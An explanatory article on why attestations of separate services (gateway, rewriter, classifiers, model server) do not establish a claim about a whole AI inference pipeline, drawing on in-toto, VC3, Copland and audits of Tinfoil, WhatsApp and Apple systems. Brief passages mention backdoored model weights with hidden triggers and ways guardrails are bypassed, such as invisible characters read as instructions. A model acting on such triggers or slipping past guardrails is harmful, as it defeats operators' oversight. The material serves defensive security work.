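# Combining attestations of separate services into a claim about a whole AI inference pipeline

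## The services behind one response, and what an attestation of one service says

Requests to a hosted language model usually pass through other programs. Before a prompt reaches the model, one program may check the sender's account, another may reword the prompt, and another may screen it for forbidden content. A program may also screen the answer before the sender receives it. Each of these programs is a service, which runs on its own machines and exchanges messages with the others over a network. The services that handle one request form an inference pipeline.

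Customers and auditors may want evidence of what such a pipeline did. A hospital may need to know that no operator could read a patient's notes, and an auditor may need to know that a particular safety filter examined a particular answer. A pipeline claim is a statement of this kind about the whole path of one request, such as "this response came from model M, and guardrail G approved it". A guardrail is a classifier or rule set, separate from the main model, that can block or change a request or response. The available evidence is narrower. It consists mostly of attestations, which are signed statements that each cover one program, either how someone built it or what code a particular machine is running.

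### Six services and seven links

Take a request that passes through six services in a row.

1. The **gateway** receives the client's request, checks the client's credentials and selects where to send it.
2. The **prompt rewriter** edits the text. It may add the operator's standing instructions, insert documents from a search, or shorten a long conversation.
3. The **input classifier** scores the rewritten prompt against a content policy, and blocks it or lets it through.
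4. The **tokenizer service** converts the text into tokens, the sequence of integers that the model takes as input.
5. The **model server** holds the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training), generates an answer and converts it back to text.
6. The **output classifier** screens the answer before it goes to the client.

The path has seven links, including the one from the client to the gateway and the one from the output classifier back to the client. In real deployments, the answer often returns through the gateway, and many model servers do their own tokenizing. The example keeps the services separate so that it includes every boundary.

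Different organisations own these pieces for ordinary commercial reasons. A gateway lets a customer reach many model providers through one address and one key, with billing and quotas in one place. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the gateway authenticates the caller, selects from a pool an account with the upstream (the next service or provider to which a service forwards a request), attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, relays the streamed response and records token usage. To do this, the gateway terminates the client's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so the full text of the prompt and answer is unencrypted inside the gateway.

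The model server involves more parties. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's white paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes the model owner, who trained or adapted the model, from the data owner, who sends the prompts, and the service provider, who supplies the machines. The model owner and the data owner each want to keep something secret without having to trust anyone else involved. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists pre-trained weights, fine-tuning adapters, datasets, software packages and container images among the third-party material in current systems. Services are also updated on different schedules. A moderation team may want to replace its classifier within hours of a new kind of abuse appearing, while the model server stays unchanged for months.

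### Build provenance

Engineers use the word "attestation" for two different things, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, an industry specification for protecting software on its way from source code to user) explicitly warns against confusing them. A software attestation is an authenticated statement about a file or a set of files. Build provenance is a software attestation that records how a build system produced the file.

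The *Statement layer specification* from in-toto, a framework for securing the steps of a software supply chain, defines a short record that is commonly used for such statements. The record's *subject* lists the files the claim is about, each with a digest, which is a cryptographic hash that changes if any byte of the file changes. Its *predicateType* names the kind of claim, and its *predicate* contains the claim. A signature over the whole record shows only who made the statement. For the input classifier, the subject would hold the digest of a container image (the program packaged with its libraries), and the predicate would record which build platform produced the image, and from which repository and commit.

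The in-toto framework matches subjects only by digest and treats the file's name as an optional label. If a record lists digests under several hash algorithms, agreement on any one counts as a match. The producer and consumer must therefore agree beforehand on which algorithms to accept, and a consumer who accepts a weak one is exposed to its weaknesses.

SLSA defines a predicate with two parts. The first describes the build's inputs: the build template, the parameters an outside party could set (such as the repository and branch), and the dependencies the build fetched. The second identifies the builder. A verifier has to compare the outside parameters with the values it expects, because a genuine record may describe a build from the wrong repository. The builder's identity represents everyone the verifier trusts to have run the build faithfully.

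The specification grades builds by how hard it is to falsify this record. Build Level 1 requires only that the record exist; it may be unsigned and is trivial to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the record, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 adds protection during the build. The platform must prevent builds from influencing one another and keep the signing key out of reach of user-defined build steps. Even at Level 3, the list of dependencies is a best effort. The level also applies only to the artifact itself, not to its dependencies. SLSA explains that if every dependency had to reach the same level, work would have to begin at the far end of the supply chain, on the least risky components.

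### Remote attestation

Build provenance describes a file but does not show that a machine is running it. Remote attestation provides evidence about what the machine is running. It depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or change, within limits the hardware maker sets out.

Isolation alone doesn't tell an outsider which program is inside. So the platform computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code it loads into the environment, and the hardware signs a document that contains it. A chain of certificates links the signing key to the chip maker or cloud platform. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with an expected value. If both checks pass, Xie and colleagues conclude that a specific image is running inside a genuine enclave (another word for a TEE).

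An attacker could reuse an old signed document, so the checking party may first send a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses once, and require the signed document to contain it. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the internet standards community's reference architecture for remote attestation, explains that the nonce shows the document was signed after the checking party chose the number, but that the document may contain much older values, such as measurements from a boot weeks earlier.

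The attestation document also contains a field that the enclave's own software fills. The software typically puts the public key of the network connection there, so that the document can't be used to authenticate a different connection. This is called channel binding. The hardware signs whatever bytes the software supplies, so their meaning depends on the measured code. A badly written program can obtain a valid signature over a misleading value.

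RFC 9334 also defines the roles in attestation. The *attester* produces *evidence*, such as the signed document. The *verifier* checks this evidence against reference values and issues an *attestation result*, which may be a plain yes or no or a longer list of findings. The *relying party* uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to send a confidential prompt. One program may hold several of these roles.

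### From reviewed source to a running model server

Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that even if an expert reads the model server's source code and finds no fault in it, this does not yet give assurance about the program in the enclave, because the compiled binary may differ from the source. Someone may have broken into the build environment, or the party that controls the build may have added a function that an outsider reading the source would never see.

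Tinfoil, a company that sells inference inside TEEs, documents one way to close this gap for a single service.

1. Tinfoil lists hashes of the firmware, the machine image and the model weights in a configuration file, and commits the file to a public GitHub repository.
2. When a new release appears there, an automated GitHub workflow builds the image and calculates the measurement that the hardware ought to report later.
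3. The workflow signs this expected measurement and enters it in the transparency log of Sigstore, a public signing service. The log is append-only, so nobody can quietly withdraw or alter an entry.
4. At boot, the processor measures the firmware and the kernel. The boot process then compares the configuration file with a hash of that file on the kernel's command line.
5. The weights load from disk after boot, so the processor does not measure them. A Linux component called dm-verity checks every block it reads against the hash in the configuration file.
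6. The client's software fetches the signed document from the enclave and follows its certificates to an AMD root certificate that the software already contains. It fetches the log bundle, checks its signatures and compares the two measurements. Before it sends any prompt, it confirms that the server's connection key matches the one in the document.

Steps 4 and 5 form a chain of hashes. The attested command line contains the hash of the configuration file, which contains the hash of the weights. A changed weight file therefore fails the check even though the processor never hashed it. The chain also covers the graphics processors in a similar way. The boot process checks their attestations and stops if one fails, and the client relies on that check without repeating it.

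In RFC 9334's terms, the enclave is the attester and the logged measurement is a reference value. The client's software is both verifier and relying party, so the attestation result never leaves the program. A company could instead run the verifier as a separate service that sends signed results to many clients, who would then have to trust that service. A service can also have more than one role. Tinfoil's gateway, for example, is an attester to the client and a verifier of the model server.

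The log publicly connects each release to a measurement. If the operator issues a special build for one victim, a client that requires a log entry will reject it unless the operator also logs the build, which leaves public evidence of it. The log cannot show that the workflow compiled the source faithfully. To check that, other parties need to build the same source and get the same bytes. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, this requires every stage to be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging the enclave image. Tinfoil states that its machine image is reproducible byte for byte.

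A reproducible build provides little assurance until someone reproduces it. SLSA therefore reserves the term "verified reproducible" for builds that two or more independent platforms have corroborated, and notes that rebuilders who all run the same vulnerable software may be compromised by the same attack. A matching rebuild also does not help if the source is bad, because it reproduces the same fault.

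### Artifact, instance and request

Much of the confusion about attested AI services comes from failing to distinguish the artifact, the running instance, and the handling of a request. The artifact is a file. The running instance is a machine, or an isolated part of one, with that file loaded. The handling of a request is an event in which particular input arrives at an instance and particular output leaves it.

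| Object | What identifies it | Evidence about it | What may still be untrue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | Digest | Build provenance | That any machine is running it |
| Running instance | Measurement, plus a key that the instance holds | Remote attestation | That a given request reached this instance |
| Handling of one request | Hashes of input and output, plus the instance's identity | A receipt (a signed record of the request), if the service issues one | That other services on the path did their part |

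If an operator runs the input classifier on forty machines, one artifact has forty instances, which may handle millions of requests in a month. The image's provenance is the same for every instance and request. A remote attestation covers one instance, and a load balancer may send the next request to another.

Two instances with the same measurement can also behave differently. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic enclave program that can load many models. Its measurement identifies the inference software but not the model, unless something like Tinfoil's chain of hashes links the weights to the measurement. Tinfoil also offers customers encrypted storage volumes that persist between boots and that the measurement doesn't cover. An operator could restore an older copy of such a volume without changing the measurement.

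Tinfoil's client finishes its checks before it sends the prompt, so the document it examined cannot contain anything about that prompt. The formal model in Xie and colleagues goes further, with an operation that runs the loaded program Q on an input *in* and returns a signed quote over the measurement, the input, the output and any bytes the caller supplies. Their definition of execution integrity requires that an attacker have only a negligible chance of getting an output *out′* accepted when *out′* ≠ Run(Q, *in*). This property is strong, but it covers only what happens after the input reaches the enclave. If the prompt rewriter dropped a sentence beforehand, the model server can still run correctly on the shortened text and sign an accurate quote over it.

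### What a valid attestation leaves open

A program can match its expected measurement and still be wrong. An attested output classifier, for example, may miss half of what it should catch. Xie and colleagues write, "Attestation proves code identity, not benignity", and a measurement indicates good code only if it can be traced to source that someone has audited and built reproducibly. SLSA likewise excludes code quality and dishonest producers from its scope. One of its own examples is SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware product that was itself malicious; a closed-source product of that kind could have valid provenance.

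The difficulty is greater with model weights, because nobody can audit them by reading them. Tan and colleagues observe that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a rare trigger. A backdoored model's digest is as stable as a clean model's, so a client can verify that the server loaded exactly the weights the model owner published without learning how they respond to the trigger.

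Relying on an attestation also requires trusting the hardware. Xie and colleagues, who design an attested gateway, assume a sound hardware root of trust and exclude physical and side-channel attacks from their threat model, though they acknowledge that such attacks can leak an enclave's state. (A side-channel attack infers secrets from by-products of computation such as timing or memory access.) Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the attester, or the factory process that installs its signing key, can also forge evidence. Evidence signed with a stolen key passes the same cryptographic check as genuine evidence, so the verifier has to learn of the theft some other way, for example from the chip maker. Because physical possession of a machine allows further attacks, Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may accept only particular devices, such as those on its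 owner's premises, rather than every device a manufacturer has made.

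## Why six attested services do not make an attested pipeline

Suppose a client has checked an attestation from each of the six services in the example, and every signature and measurement is correct. The client then knows which programs are running on six machines, but not whether its request went through them or in what form. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, describes current attestation as mainly bilateral, with one verifier checking one enclave. If A has verified B and B has verified C, no TEE architecture has a built-in way to extend a user's trust to C, and according to the survey nobody has yet proposed a complete set of rules for doing so.

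Software distributors faced a similar problem earlier. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) describes how attackers broke into a web server and redirected downloads of Linux Mint, a free operating system, to a modified disk image. Every package in the image had a signature. The checksums on the site did not match the altered image, but users could install it without checking them, and within a couple of hours the attackers controlled a network of a hundred machines.

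### The claim and its seven premises

A pipeline claim names a request *x*, a response *y*, a program for each position on the path, a set of permitted routes, and the guardrails that had to approve. In the example, it is true when there are seven messages *m*₀ to *m*₆, one for each link, with *m*₀ = *x* and *m*₆ = *y*, that meet three conditions:

- For each *i* from 1 to 6, an instance of the *i*-th program received *m*ᵢ₋₁ and produced *m*ᵢ from it.
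- The sequence of instances is one of the permitted routes.
- Each guardrail approved the text that the model actually read or wrote, and no text went further without that approval.

A claim about a pipeline may leave some of its services unspecified. "This response came from model M, and guardrail G approved it" specifies only the model server and the output classifier. The claim still depends on the link between them, because G may have approved a different response.

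The argument from attested services to a pipeline claim has seven premises. Each premise below is followed by a case in which every attestation is valid but the claim is false.

1. Each service is the reviewed program. The verifier's list of accepted measurements still includes an old debugging build of the output classifier that approves everything, and the operator runs that build.
2. Each service passes data only to another verified service. A setting outside the tokenizer service's measurement directs it to an unattested model server, while the attested one stands idle.
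3. What one service sends is what the next receives. The prompt rewriter encrypts each paragraph as a separate message, and the network operator discards the last one without either service noticing.
4. The route was permitted. After a timeout, the gateway sends the request to attested servers in a country that the customer has excluded.
5. Nothing got past the guardrail. The output classifier forwards the answer as it arrives and reaches its verdict, a refusal, after the client has read the text.
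6. The services read the data alike. The input classifier ignores a run of invisible characters, which the tokenizer service converts into tokens that the model reads as an instruction.
7. The evidence for each premise is strong enough. The only evidence that the output classifier approved this answer is a line in the operator's own log, which the operator typed in by hand.

If the first six premises are true, the claim follows. The right programs were running, and each received exactly what the previous one sent, so an unbroken series of messages leads from *x* to *y*. The route was permitted. The guardrails' decisions determined what was passed on, and those decisions were about the same text the model handled.

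The premise about evidence differs from the other six because it concerns whether anyone is entitled to believe them. If it fails, one of the others may be false without anybody finding out. A common format for evidence does not solve this. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) proposes an envelope for passing evidence between organisations, with fields for the issuer, the status of the evidence and the ways to challenge it, but acknowledges that the envelope "does not convert producer assertions into ground truth".

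Attestations mostly support the premise that each service is running the reviewed program. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, explain that measuring the gateway cannot also establish the route, because providers, permissions and prices change more often than the gateway's code and its developers cannot fix them all in one measured image.

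### Whether reviewed properties combine

Even if all seven premises hold, the pipeline claim does not include the conclusion that the answer is safe. The customer will usually want to draw that conclusion on the grounds that reviewers tested the guardrail and found that it worked.

Computer scientists use assume-guarantee reasoning to verify large programs piece by piece. They give each component a contract of the form "if the surroundings satisfy this assumption, the component guarantees that result". Before combining two components, they have to show that each one's assumption holds in the presence of the other.

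A guardrail's test results often depend on the model behind it. Suppose testers send 1,000 forbidden prompts through the input classifier to model M. The classifier stops 900, and M refuses 95 of the 100 that get through, so 5 prompts in 1,000 produce a forbidden answer. The operator then replaces M with model N, which refuses only 40 of the same 100. Now 60 prompts in 1,000 produce a forbidden answer, although the classifier has the same measurement and makes the same decisions.

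Testing the classifier and the model separately does not show how often forbidden prompts will get past both. If the classifier misses 10% of forbidden prompts and the model would answer 5% of them, the combined rate is 0.5% only if the two kinds of failure are unrelated. They may be related, because a prompt in a rare language may get past both. If the classifier misses every prompt that the model would answer, the combined rate is 5%.

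The assumption may also be about the input. Reviewers may have tested the classifier on short questions like those people type, whereas the prompt rewriter sends it thirty pages of search results with a question at the end. Two teams can also rely on each other. The model's developers may relax its refusals because a classifier stands in front of it, while the classifier's developers set a lenient threshold because the model refuses most bad requests. Each contract is then reasonable only if the other team has not loosened its own safeguard in the same way.

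An operator can avoid part of this by testing each classifier together with each model and allowing only routes that use pairs that passed. But every new version of either one then needs a new joint test, which delays urgent updates.

Security proofs have assumptions of the same kind. Wang and Tian prove that a client of their attested gateway will almost never confirm a result that has the wrong request, route, response or charge. The proof concerns an abstract protocol, and they list what a real program must do before the result applies to it:

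- Both ends must parse the data in the same way.
- Signatures must cover the request and the particular channel.
- Each acceptance must use a fresh context.
- The record must include every attempt to call a model, retries among them.
- The program may sign only after it has validated the completed response.

A matching measurement does not show that the gateway's code does these things. Wang and Tian also leave the model provider outside the proof. Their gateway can show that it called a particular provider and requested a model by name, but not which model the provider ran.

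### Matching each output to the next input

Torres-Arias and colleagues designed in-toto for software supply chains, where attackers could still alter files between steps that were each secured separately. The project owner signs a *layout* that lists the required steps, the keys that may sign for each step, and rules about the files. Whoever carries out a step then signs a *link*, which records hashes of the step's input files (the materials) and output files (the products).

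A MATCH rule requires a material of one step to have the same hash as a product of an earlier one. In Torres-Arias and colleagues' example, the build step may compile only the source file that came out of the tagging step. Before installing the software, the user's machine checks the layout's expiry date and the owner's signature on it. It then checks that every step has enough correctly signed links and applies the rules. The hashes won't match if someone alters a file between two steps, and a link will be missing if someone skips a step.

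For the inference pipeline, the layout would have six steps, and each service would sign a link for each request. MATCH rules would compare the prompt that the input classifier received with the one that the rewriter produced, and do the same for each later handoff. The client would get direct evidence that each service received what the previous one sent, and would also notice if a request had skipped a classifier.

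But in-toto's design does not fit single requests well. A layout describes one expected chain for a product that many people install, whereas a gateway may choose among many routes for each request, and somebody would have to sign a layout for each route. The link format also has no dedicated field to identify a run. Two users who send the same prompt produce the same hash, so an operator could reuse the classifier's link from one request in another. To prevent this, the services would need to include a request identifier in what they sign, and the client would need to check it.

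Guardrails are also vulnerable to what Torres-Arias and colleagues call a fake check. A step such as running a test suite produces no files, so no later hash depends on whether it took place. An attacker who holds the key for that step can sign a link for a test that never ran. A similar problem arises when a classifier approves a prompt and passes it on unchanged, because the prompt has the same hash whether or not the classifier checked it. An operator can make forgery harder by keeping the signing key inside the attested classifier. The layout can also require several parties to perform the step and report the same result. In-toto limits the damage because the key for one step doesn't allow an attacker to sign for the others.

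Tan and colleagues have proposed in-toto records for the training and release of language models. They cover a model's data, code and settings, and a gate checks them before the model enters service. These records are evidence about an artifact and include no link for a client's own request.

### Checking that no message went missing

A layout works because its author knows the steps in advance. In *VC3* (Schuster, Costa and colleagues, 2015), the number of machines can change during the work. The system runs large data-processing jobs on a cloud without trusting its operator. The jobs use MapReduce, in which machines called mappers each process portions of the input and send results to machines called reducers, which combine them.

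Every mapper and reducer ran its code in an enclave. This was not enough, because the processor protects only the memory of one computer. Encrypting all the traffic was not enough either, since the cloud operator could still drop or duplicate messages. VC3 therefore adds a protocol for the job as a whole:

1. The user gives a verifier the identifiers of all input portions and the number of reducers.
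2. Each mapper refuses to process the same portion twice. It counts the messages it sends to each reducer, and puts the total in a closing message.
3. A reducer that receives the wrong number of messages, or a duplicate, stops without sending its final report.
4. Each mapper reports to the verifier which portions it processed. Each reducer reports its outputs and the mappers it heard from.
5. The verifier accepts the outputs only if every reducer reported exactly once, all reducers heard from the same mappers, and the mappers together processed every portion exactly once.

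The overhead is small. A job with 10 mappers and 4 reducers needs 14 reports to the verifier and 40 closing messages between machines. A mapper's report contains 16 bytes for each portion of input, and each portion is typically 64 megabytes or more.

In the inference pipeline, each service would report what it received and sent, and a verifier that the client trusts would accept the answer only if all six reports agreed. The verifier would then detect the discarded paragraph in the third counterexample, because the rewriter's report would not match the classifier's.

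VC3 is simple largely because it has a single user, who supplies the processing code. Every enclave runs the same package and receives the same set of job keys. The six services have several owners, who would first have to agree on message formats and on who may hold which key. VC3 also assumes that the user's code may contain mistakes but is never malicious. This is reasonable for an analyst's own program, but less so for software from a company the client has never dealt with. Finally, VC3's verifier gives its verdict only when the job is finished, whereas people expect to read a chatbot's answer as the model writes it.

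### Measuring the services in the right order

In-toto and VC3 both start from participants whose keys or code the verifier already has reason to trust. Copland, a language that Ramsdell, Rowe and colleagues (2019), in *Orchestrating Layered Attestations*, introduced for attestation requests, addresses how a verifier builds up that trust. Its phrases specify what to measure, where, and in what order. In one of their examples, a company wants to check a machine *p* before it joins the office network. The machine has a better protected area, *q*. Without its detailed arguments, the phrase is:

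@q ((KIM p → SIG) ≺ @p (USM → SIG))

The symbol @q sends the request to *q*, where KIM measures the operating system's kernel at *p*. The arrow passes the result to SIG, which signs it. The symbol ≺ means this must finish before *p* measures its own application software (USM) and signs that result.

If *p* measured its applications first, a compromised kernel could interfere with the measurement and make altered software look clean. More generally, Ramsdell and colleagues say that if a component takes measurements before it has been measured itself, its results and everything that depends on them lose their value. They proved that every execution that obeys Copland's rules follows the order a phrase requires, and used the program Coq to check the proof.

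A client could use one Copland phrase to request measurements of the gateway, the rewriter and each later service, in that order. This would be useful where each service checks the next, because the gateway's check of the rewriter provides little assurance until the gateway itself has been checked.

However, every service would need software that executes Copland phrases faithfully. *An Infrastructure for Faithful Execution of Remote Attestation Protocols* (2020) attributes the guarantee about order ultimately to the behaviour of the Copland Virtual Machine, the program that executes the phrases. Signatures alone cannot provide this guarantee. *Principles of Layered Attestation* (2016) shows that signed reports can establish the order in which a machine recorded its evidence, but the machine may have generated that evidence in a different order.

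The machines may also need redesigning. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* that attestations covering only a few components can mislead the relying party. They built a Linux system in layers so that only a limited set of components mattered, and reported a performance overhead of about 1.3%. They later applied the same principles to AMD's confidential-computing hardware. The low overhead is encouraging, but each owner in the pipeline would have to restructure its service. The resulting evidence would still describe the state of machines. An attacker could corrupt a service after it is measured but before the prompt arrives, and no part of a Copland phrase identifies a particular prompt.

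### A local rule with a global result

Proof-carrying data is a cryptographic technique that attaches a proof to data as it passes between parties. *Proof-Carrying Data and Hearsay Arguments from Signature Cards* (Chiesa and Tromer, 2010) illustrates it with three people. Alice applies one function to an input and sends the result to Bob. Bob applies a second function to what he receives and sends his result to Carol. Carol wants to know whether Bob's result is the correct output of the two functions applied in turn to Alice's input.

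The system's designer writes a rule, called a compliance predicate, that applies to one participant at a time. *Breaking the $O(\sqrt n)$-Bit Barrier* (2020), a later paper on agreement among many computers, formally defines the computation as a graph without cycles whose vertices are participants and whose edges are messages. The rule must hold at each vertex for the participant's own input and its incoming and outgoing messages.

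Each message comes with a short proof that its sender and everyone earlier in its history obeyed the rule. Bob uses Alice's proof to make a new one that covers both Alice and Bob, so Carol checks only Bob's. The last recipient has one short proof to check, however long the chain becomes.

For the inference pipeline, the rule could require that every sender ran a program from an approved list, that the tokenizer service accepted only text the input classifier had approved, and that the final message carried the output classifier's approval. The client would check one proof attached to the answer, without contacting any of the services. Of the four approaches, this comes closest to the pipeline claim, because a single rule could express conditions on programs, messages, routes and guardrails.

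The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to make the proofs. The model server would have to prove that it had correctly carried out the very large number of arithmetic operations behind each answer. In 2015, Schuster and colleagues considered several cryptographic techniques, including proofs of correct computation. They used enclaves instead because they judged that none of these techniques could then meet their goals for general distributed computing without slowing it by orders of magnitude.

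An enclave can also replace the proof. It checks that its own step follows the rule, checks the signature on the incoming message and signs the outgoing one. The client must then trust the hardware of every service on the path. The original design also relies on trusted hardware, since Chiesa and Tromer assume that each prover has access to a simple trusted device, essentially a card that produces signatures.

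With either version, someone still has to choose a good rule. It must be one a computer can evaluate quickly, such as "the classifier returned *approve*" rather than "the answer is harmless." The proof will be valid even if the classifier was never tested with the model in use.

### The chance that some link fails

The formal approaches treat a premise as true or false. In practice, each part of a pipeline has some chance of failing, and a client may want to know the chance that the whole pipeline fails. Suppose that, for any one request, each of the seven links loses, alters or misdirects its message with a probability of at most 1%. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so the chance that at least one link fails is at most 7 × 1% = 7%.

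The calculation holds whether or not the links fail independently, which matters because services often share software and operators. If each link fails on exactly 1% of requests and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one link fails is 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 6.8%. If all seven links use the same faulty library and always fail together, the chance is 1%. It reaches 7% only if no two links ever fail on the same request.

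The bound cannot be lower than the failure rate of the weakest link. If engineers improve six of the links until each fails once in a billion requests, the bound falls from 7% to slightly above 1%, and improving those six further barely lowers it. If the seven links share a 1% total equally, each can fail in at most about 0.14% of requests. At 7% per request, a service that handles a million requests could have 70,000 failures on average.

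In their proof, Wang and Tian use the union bound to limit the chance that a client confirms a false result. They add up eight terms. Seven cover failures of attestation, the registry that lists approved gateway programs, the key exchange, the encrypted records, the provider's connection, the signature and the hash function. The eighth covers accidental reuse of an identifier or key. Each term applies to all the sessions in their model together, rather than to one request. The total is negligible if the cryptography is sound.

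That total omits physical attacks on the enclave and dishonest model providers, since Wang and Tian exclude both from their model. The union bound covers only the listed failures and needs a defensible probability for each. An attestation can show that a measurement matches, but it doesn't provide a failure rate. Operators can use their logs to estimate how often a link accidentally loses messages, but they can't reliably estimate deliberate interference this way, because an attacker can leave a link alone for months and then alter the one request that matters.

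## How one attested service vouches for the next, and for how long

A pipeline claim depends on each service passing data only to another verified service. So before the gateway sends a prompt to the rewriter, a program has to check the rewriter's attestation and confirm that the connection leads to the machine the attestation describes. The result does not stay valid forever, because attackers may steal keys and owners may replace the software.

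### An attested connection, step by step

Attestation documents are not secret, so anyone can copy one. When a client asks for an attestation, an impostor running a server without an enclave can request one from a genuine enclave and forward it. The signature and measurement are both correct, so a client that checks only those would encrypt its prompt for the impostor.

Channel binding prevents this by including a hash of the connection's public key in the document. The impostor can still forward the document but cannot complete a connection under that key, because the matching private key stays in the enclave's protected memory.

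Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes the whole procedure for WhatsApp's AI features, such as message summaries. These features run in enclaves so that Meta cannot read the messages. The connection uses TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and the server's certificate contains an attestation.

1. The client opens a TLS connection. Its first message contains a random number, which serves as the nonce.
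2. A program inside the enclave, the attestation agent, generates a new key pair for this request. It collects the nonce, the processor's certificates and proofs that Meta entered the loaded software in an outside company's log.
3. The agent asks the AMD processor to sign a report. The report contains measurements of the firmware and kernel, a hash of the new public key and a hash of the material from step 2.
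4. The agent puts the report and the other material into a certificate, signs it with the new private key and sends it to the client.
5. The client compares the nonce with the one it sent, the certificate's public key with the hash in the report, and the measurements with the log proofs. It follows the processor's certificates to an AMD root key stored in the app, and looks for the software on a list of revoked versions.
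6. If every check passes, the client completes the connection and sends its request.

A web browser would normally reject such a certificate because no outside authority has vouched for the key. Here the processor's signature takes the authority's place, since it covers a hash of the key.

Code on a web page cannot inspect the certificate of the connection it uses, so Tinfoil lets browser clients encrypt the body of each request to a second key, separate from the TLS key, that the enclave's attestation also covers. A customer's proxy can then end the TLS connection, add an API key and forward the request without being able to read the prompt. The headers stay readable, which is enough for routing and billing.

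A hash of the key still leaves the rest of the handshake (the opening exchange of messages) outside the attestation. The security consultancy Trail of Bits reviewed the WhatsApp system before its launch and, in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, recommends attesting to a value derived from the record of the whole handshake. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review by the security firm NCC Group, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reported a related weakness in Google's private AI service, where the protocol that connects phones to the service did not verify a complete record of its messages. They rated the risk as low and did not determine whether an attacker could exploit the weakness.

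Their review also gives an example of how such a check can go wrong. One function in Google's library verifies the channel binding for each successful result in a list of attestation results. If the list contains no successful result, the function verifies nothing and reports success. Anderson and colleagues did not expect this to happen in normal use, but suggested that the function return a failure instead.

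### Who checks the second service

Channel binding protects one connection. In the six-service example, five more connections carry the request from one service to the next, and the client takes no part in any of them.

A client that tries to check all six attestations itself may be unable to reach the later services, which often accept connections only from inside the operator's network. Even if it can reach them, it learns that a genuine input classifier is running somewhere, but not that the rewriter is connected to that classifier. To be sure of that, the client would have to pass the data between services itself, sending the prompt to the rewriter, then the result to the classifier, and so on. This adds a round trip for each service and shows the client everything that passes between them, including standing instructions the operator may want to keep private.

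Transitive verification leaves these checks to the services. The client verifies the gateway, whose code sends nothing to a rewriter it has not verified. The rewriter's code does the same for the input classifier, and so on down the path. If the gateway is running the reviewed program, and that program checks the next service correctly, then the prompt can only have gone to a service that passed the check.

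In exchange for this convenience, the client relies on the gateway's verification code, and nothing the client checks would reveal a mistake in that code. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports a high-severity finding that the servers running language models did not verify the attestations of their NVIDIA GPUs. A phone could have verified everything sent to it without learning that this check was missing. Meta says the virtual machine now checks the GPU at startup and shuts down if the check fails.

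The client also relies on the gateway's list of accepted measurements. If the gateway accepts three versions of the rewriter, the client has in effect accepted all three, even if the client's owner doesn't know about them. If the list is compiled into the gateway, it is part of the gateway's measurement, so reviewers can read it and the operator cannot change it unnoticed. If the list is a setting outside the measurement, the operator can add a malicious rewriter without changing the gateway's attestation.

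### Tinfoil's router

Tinfoil runs two enclaves in a row. The client checks the router, which Tinfoil also calls the orchestrator, and the router checks the server that runs the model. The router is compiled with a file that assigns each model to one source-code repository. Before the router admits a model server, it checks the server's attestation against the latest release from the assigned repository. For requests to that server, it then accepts only the connection key named in the attestation.

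The file is part of the router's measurement, so Tinfoil cannot assign a model to another repository without releasing a new router with a different measurement. An unattested backend supplies the addresses of candidate servers but nothing else that affects the choice of program. But the router's measurement covers only the repository's name, not the measurement of each release, so anyone who can publish a release there can change the model server's program without changing the router. They could not do this secretly, because the router also requires an entry in Sigstore's public log.

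Tinfoil explains that the client checks only the router's attestation by default. The client can also ask the router for a list of the model servers it has admitted, with the release, expected measurement and key fingerprint for each. The list also includes any servers that failed the check. Each response includes a header naming the server that produced it. Both the list and the header come from the router, so they are as reliable as the router's code.

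By design, the router also sends the unattested backend the customer's API key, the model's name, the time and the number of tokens for each request, but none of the text. This is consistent with a claim that no operator could read the prompt, but it rules out a claim that only attested machines received data identifying the customer.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduced a cloud service of the same name for features that need larger models than Apple's devices can run. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on those devices. They found that a background program validates the attestation of the server, which Apple calls a node, and sends the request. The device encrypts the request for the node and routes it through another company's relay, which hides the device's network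 address. Apple's gateway checks an access token attached to the outside of the request but, unlike the commercial gateways that Xie and colleagues studied, does not decrypt the text.

More than one node may work on a request. Nodes validate the attestations of other nodes on behalf of the user's device, according to the one-sentence summary of the "Transitive Trust" chapter in Apple's security guide, as recorded by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents. Another chapter of the guide describes an agent that runs on "proxy nodes" and calls tools on other nodes. So the device would verify the proxy node and rely on it to verify the nodes that run the tools.

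Users can look at transparency records on their devices, and researchers can run Apple's published server software in a test environment. But Apple has released only part of the source code, and Dittmar and colleagues note that outsiders cannot reproduce the builds.

They also found cases in which the live service did not behave as Apple had described. In the published source code, a node validates the signature on one of the device's access tokens, but when Dittmar and colleagues overwrote that signature with zeros, the node still processed the request. They concluded that the check exists but seems to be switched off. Apple's documentation also says that the node verifies that one token was derived from another, yet the service accepted mismatched tokens from two different computers. These tokens control access and are not used for attestation, but transitive trust also depends on checks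 that one server makes out of the user's sight. In this case, someone who relied on the source code would have been wrong about which checks were active.

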